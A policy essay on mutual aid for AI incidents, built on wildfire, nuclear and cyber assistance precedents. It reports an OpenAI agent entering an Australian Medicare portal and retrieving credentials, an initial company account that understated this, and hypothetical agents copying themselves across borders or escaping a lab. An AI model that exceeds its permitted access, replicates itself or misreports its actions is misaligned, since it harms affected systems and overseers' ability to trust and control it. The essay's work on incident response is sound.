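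Confidentiality needs some exceptions. Helpers must be free to warn people in danger and report what the law requires. They should also be able to tell other labs about a flaw in shared software, waiting briefly for repairs if an immediate warning would help attackers. Otherwise, a lab that caused an incident could use the agreement to keep its victims from finding out.

Rival companies planning a merger already handle each other's secrets by appointing a clean team, a small group that sees the sensitive data and gives everyone else only the conclusions. Its members don't work on competing products and may have to stay away from such work for some months afterwards.

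For AI labs, that waiting period could cost more than the help itself. Suppose 12 engineers must spend six months, or about 1,000 working hours each, on other work that is half as valuable to their employer. At $300 an hour, the employer loses $150,000 per engineer and $1.8 million in total, more than twice the $814,488 bill for the whole mission. A compact should require a long wait only for people who saw training methods or unreleased designs. Someone who only replaced stolen passwords could return to normal work the next day.

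The restriction also has to bind the lab rather than the engineer. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. An engineer could help at one lab, then resign and join another, bound only by the duty to keep secrets.

A neutral intermediary, such as an independent evaluator, can keep the host's secrets from its rivals. The evaluator could examine the host's model, work out how it got past its safeguards, and describe the weakness to other labs without revealing how the host trained it. This is slower than bringing in a rival's experts, and the evaluator may know less about how such models work. It suits the days after an attack better than the first few hours.

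An intermediary can also match two companies' evidence without reading it. Each member would turn the server names and account details from its investigation into coded fingerprints, using a secret key that the intermediary doesn't have. The intermediary would compare the fingerprints and put two companies in touch if any matched. If OpenAI had submitted the names of its test servers to such a service in July 2026, Hugging Face could have found the match as soon as it entered the server name it had discovered. The method works only for exact matches, so members would have to agree on how to write the names. Hugging Face would also have needed the key, so the service would have to admit victims within hours, even those that had never joined the compact.

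## Help across national borders

In 2000 a shortage of experienced supervisors kept some US firefighters off the wildfires, because safety rules forbid sending crews to the front line without enough supervision. Australia and New Zealand, where it was winter, sent 97 fire managers. Interior Department official Tim Hartzell told a House Judiciary Committee hearing that these managers allowed the country to train and use another 1,000 front-line firefighters (*Tort Liability Under the Temporary Emergency Wildfire Suppression Act*, 2002). In an AI incident, a few foreign specialists in model behaviour might likewise make many local engineers more useful.

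### The legal status of a foreign firefighter

After that season, the United States negotiated lasting agreements with both countries. *International Support in Wildland Fire Suppression*, a US government summary, records one with three Australian states in September 2001. Other Australian states couldn't sign because American law didn't treat visiting firefighters as federal employees, so a homeowner could have sued an Australian supervisor personally. By June 2002, fires had burned twice as much land as by the same date in 2000. The US government wanted about 100 more supervisors, but the liability problem was still unsolved.

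Since 2011, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 1856n–1* has let the government agree to treat a foreign firefighter as a federal employee if somebody sues over the firefighter's work. That person can then sue only the United States. In return, the foreign fire service must take on the liability of American firefighters who help it. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 1856m* defines this as paying any judgment, settlement and legal costs, and arranging a lawyer for the firefighter.

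The law counts private foreign organisations as fire organisations if they have firefighting resources. A similar AI law could cover engineers from a British or Canadian lab. It shouldn't copy the rule that lets the government pay for foreign firefighters only when no American ones are reasonably available. Under such a rule, officials could lose a day establishing that no one in the United States understood a particular model.

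### From request to return

The United States exchanges firefighting help with Australia, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand and Portugal, according to the Department of the Interior. Requests go from one country's national coordination centre to the other's. NIFC's *Arrangement Between the Department of Agriculture and the Department of the Interior* (2026) covers the details for Canada, and its *Operating Plan for the Exchange of Wildland Fire Management Resources* (2026) covers those for Australia.

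| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Entry papers | At least 24 hours before crews set out | 72 hours before departure, if possible |
| Length of assignment | 14 days, excluding travel | Negotiated each time |
| Qualifications | The host accepts them as equivalent | The two sides agree on equivalents before departure |
| Notice to withdraw crews | 24 hours | 72 hours, in writing |

The host's commander assigns the work, but a representative from the crew's own country accompanies them and looks after their health and welfare. The host can't move someone to a different job without approval from the sending country. An AI compact should copy this rule, because an engineer who came to read logs may not be qualified to change live systems.

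The host pays a flat daily rate for each person, which covers wages, overtime and hazard pay. Under the Australian plan, the rate is halved for rest days, so the host pays 13 daily rates for 12 days of work and two of rest. Travel and lodging are extra. Under the Canadian plan, the two sides waive claims against each other for damage, injury or death, except for wilful misconduct or "wanton indifference for the consequences".

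Neither plan overrides immigration law, so border officials can turn away a qualified firefighter, possibly for a drink-driving conviction alone. AI responders can avoid the border by working remotely. This matters because 72 hours of paperwork would have taken about as long as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

States and provinces also help one another directly. Besides the northeastern compact, forest fire compacts link states and provinces around the Great Lakes and in the Northwest. A compact for general emergencies links New England with eastern Canada. Under the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Enter Into the International Emergency Management Assistance Compact*, the command rules also apply during joint training, so crews can practise under the rules they would follow in an emergency.

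Signing an agreement can take months, even between neighbours. The digital signatures on NIFC's *BC NWUS Wildfire Response Border Arrangement 2025* (2025), which covers British Columbia and the American Northwest, are dated from April to December 2024.

### The air tanker crash of January 2020

On 23 January 2020 an American C-130 air tanker crashed while fighting a bushfire near Peak View, New South Wales, killing its crew of three Americans. Their employer, Coulson Aviation, was working under contract for Australian fire authorities, so the contract mattered more than the arrangement between the two governments, which mainly covers help that fire agencies send each other.

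In its final report, published in August 2022, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded that the aircraft had probably met a sudden change in wind after dropping retardant and had stalled too low to recover. The state's Rural Fire Service had first sent the C-130 to a different fire. The pilot of a smaller aircraft assigned to supervise from the air had already refused to go there because of the weather, and another tanker's crew had reported dangerous conditions. The fire service didn't pass all of this on to the C-130's crew. The crew judged for themselves that the first fire was unsuitable and went on to the second, where they crashed.

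The crew had the right to refuse, but they decided without knowing that other pilots had refused. The Bureau found that the fire service had no procedure for telling pilots about refusals. Coulson's C-130 manual and simulator training also did not cover recovery from such winds. An AI incident commander should record every refused task, with the reason, and show the record to the next team. If one lab's engineers decline to open an intruder's file because their test machine is not isolated, engineers from another lab need to know.

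The two countries didn't have to negotiate over who would investigate, because under international aviation rules the country where a crash happens leads, and the country where the aircraft is registered can appoint a representative. The US-Canada fire plan is weaker, providing only that the sending side "should be invited" to join an accident investigation. An AI agreement should give the helpers' country a right to take part in the investigation.

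Australian law also generally bars the use of the Bureau's reports as evidence in civil and criminal trials, which encourages witnesses to be candid. The investigators still lacked one important source, because the cockpit voice recorder hadn't recorded the flight. An AI compact should require someone to check that logging works before helpers begin.

### The nuclear assistance convention

Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, sets terms for sending help. More than 120 states have joined it.

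A state can ask another for help directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), even if the accident began outside its territory. The other state must reply promptly, but it can refuse. Unless they agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the work on its territory, and the visiting team's own leader supervises its people and equipment. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the response.

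The assisting state may give its help free or charge for it. In deciding which, it is supposed to consider where the accident started and whether the requesting state is poor or has no nuclear plants. The same rule would suit AI incidents, since many victims will be in countries that have no large AI lab.

The requesting state gives foreign helpers immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work. It also deals with claims by outsiders and compensates the assisting state for injured staff and lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct. But states can opt out of these promises when they join, and several have. China, for example, doesn't accept the compensation rules where the helpers were grossly negligent. A team's protection can depend on where it goes, so a lawyer has to check before the team leaves. An AI treaty should allow fewer opt-outs and list them in a single published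 table.

States appear to have used the convention only a few dozen times in four decades, mostly for small accidents. Brazil asked for foreign help in 1987 after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, which killed four people. Later requests have often concerned lost radioactive sources or workers who needed specialist treatment abroad. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan received much of its foreign help through direct arrangements with other governments. The convention has been useful, but its record doesn't show how well it would work in a disaster that affected several countries at once.

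### The EU's reserve of private responders

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of approved private security firms that the EU pays under contract to be available for serious attacks. National authorities can request their help for organisations in important sectors. EU institutions and some associated countries can also request help. The Act also lets the EU fund experts whom one member state sends to another.

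The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has about €36 million to run the reserve for three years. If some of the emergency work the EU has paid for isn't needed, the firms can use the remaining time to test systems and prepare for attacks. A reserve for AI incidents should copy this arrangement so that it doesn't pay responders to sit idle.

Officials have up to 48 hours to answer a request, so a three-day intrusion could be mostly over before anyone arrives. The firms are conventional security companies, so an AI incident might still need model specialists from elsewhere. The reserve is too new to have much of a record, and no clear public count exists of how often it has responded to an emergency.

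### What governments have promised on AI

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security. As Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026), Chinese state media mentioned only "issues relating to AI". Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) adds that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

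The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

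The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is more specific. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. (Early press reports counted six governments and ten companies.) The signatories commit to sharing information and setting up early warning systems, but they recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" when it comes to helping one another. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The US and Chinese governments did not sign it, although most of the leading labs are in those two countries.

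On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Nobody has yet promised to send help under such a framework.

| Arrangement | Alerts | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions | Required for accidents that could cross borders | Terms agreed, but states can refuse |
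| EU Cyber Solidarity Act | Supports shared detection of threats | Paid responders on call |
| US–China channel | Planned | None announced |
| Paris Call | Promised, without deadlines | Signatories will consider it |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

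| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by now | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 9 |

OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency then took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had a flaw. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports.

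An agreed contact point staffed around the clock could have saved most of the last nine days. A deadline for sharing preliminary findings might have saved much of the 29 days before that. Neither would have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

A channel between governments wouldn't have been enough either unless OpenAI had told the American government promptly, so companies need to be able to use the channel themselves. The receiving country also needs someone to pass the warning on. OpenAI's agents had reached systems at four Australian agencies, two of them run by states, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company notified them on three dates over two weeks.

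The first warning may also be wrong. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but later said publicly that the agent had retrieved some. Any channel should therefore have a simple way to send corrections, so that companies don't wait until they are certain before sending a warning.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says the agent saw no individual records, though nobody has independently confirmed this. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was unclear whether the event counted as a hack. But the flaw apparently stayed open to other intruders for almost three months, and the delay damaged trust. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before a parliamentary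 inquiry in Sydney (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help develop practical ways for AI developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents. Australia could reasonably start by asking OpenAI for a named contact and a deadline.

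### Laws that get in the way

Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. A lab might therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer could examine its systems, depending on the technology and the engineer's nationality. Governments can also restrict who borrows chips remotely, even though no chips are shipped. A foreign victim could also lose access to an American model during an incident, as the temporary restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

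Governments have already eased export controls that could hinder help with cyber incidents. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls, added controls on technology for hacking software. Security researchers objected that the rules could stop them from warning one another about flaws. In 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. A similar exemption for AI could cover logs, findings and repairs, but probably not model weights.

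Data protection law makes remote help harder. Activity logs often contain personal data, and European regulators generally treat viewing it from another country as a transfer abroad, so an engineer in California who reads a French hospital's logs may need the same legal basis as one who downloads them. European law has exceptions, including one for important public interests, but a hospital's lawyers may not want to interpret them during an attack. The hospital could remove names before sharing the logs, or have a local engineer run the foreign specialist's searches and send back only the results.

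Prosecutors need evidence that a court will accept, but a formal request to another country can take many months, and a cloud provider may delete its records within weeks. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime offers a good model. Each member must have a contact point on duty at all hours and must be able to order a company to preserve data for at least 60 days while the formal request goes ahead. The United States, Australia and most of Europe are members, but China and Russia aren't. An AI agreement between members could use the same contact points, provided their staff could reach a model specialist.

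Stopping an AI system abroad is harder than preserving its records. Gruetzemacher warns that if a system spreads across borders, governments will have to coordinate their response or violate one another's sovereignty. An American official who disabled servers in Japan without permission would be attacking Japanese computers, even if the system on them had escaped from an American lab. Countries could agree in advance to isolate machines on their own territory within a few hours of receiving credible evidence.

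### Helpers who might be spies

Governments may refuse help because they fear what the helpers will learn. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, Russia took four days to accept British and Norwegian help. All 118 men aboard died, most of them at once. The 23 known to have survived at first probably lived only hours, so accepting help sooner might not have saved anyone. Five years later, when a small Russian submarine became trapped off Kamchatka, Russia asked for help much sooner. A British team used a remote-controlled vehicle to cut it free, and all seven men aboard survived.

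The 2005 rescue shows that even countries that distrust each other can sometimes exchange help. The task was narrow, the British brought their own equipment, and they could free the submarine without going inside. An AI equivalent might be a tool for detecting a particular intruder, which the receiving country could inspect and run itself. Investigating a rival's misbehaving model this way would be much harder.

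### Allies and rivals

Allies could exchange whole teams. The United States and Canada, for example, could adapt their fire plan by giving visiting engineers a defined legal status, clearing named people in advance and updating the terms every year. Their agreement would need to cover company staff as well as officials. It would also be lopsided, because the United States has more specialists in AI models than its allies do.

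But allies can offer staff who are awake when those at American labs are asleep. Australia can lend fire managers in July because its own fire season comes later. For AI incidents, the useful difference is in time zones rather than seasons. In December, an ordinary working day in Sydney runs from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. San Francisco time, and one in London runs from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. Teams in the three cities could watch an intruder almost around the clock without anyone working at night.

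For now, the United States and China can probably only alert each other and act in parallel. Suppose an American lab finds that its agents have copied themselves onto servers in both countries. It could tell Chinese officials, through the US government, how to recognise the agents and which network addresses they use. Each country would then disconnect the affected machines on its own territory at an agreed time and confirm that it had done so, without having to admit the other's engineers.

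An early alert could also keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the American government. A prompt admission would help, but they might not believe it, since "our AI escaped" would be a convenient excuse for a government caught spying. The sender could make the claim more credible by sharing some of the agents' records and shutting the agents down while the other side watched its own network to see whether the intrusion stopped.

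Alerts carry a risk for the sender too, because a rival could learn from a description of how the agents got in and use the same flaw against others. The alert should therefore explain how to detect and block the agents, but leave out working attack code.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular use makes silence easier to notice. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long exchanged test messages every hour. The US–China AI channel could start with a daily test and reports of minor incidents, so that the first serious warning doesn't go to someone who has never used the system.
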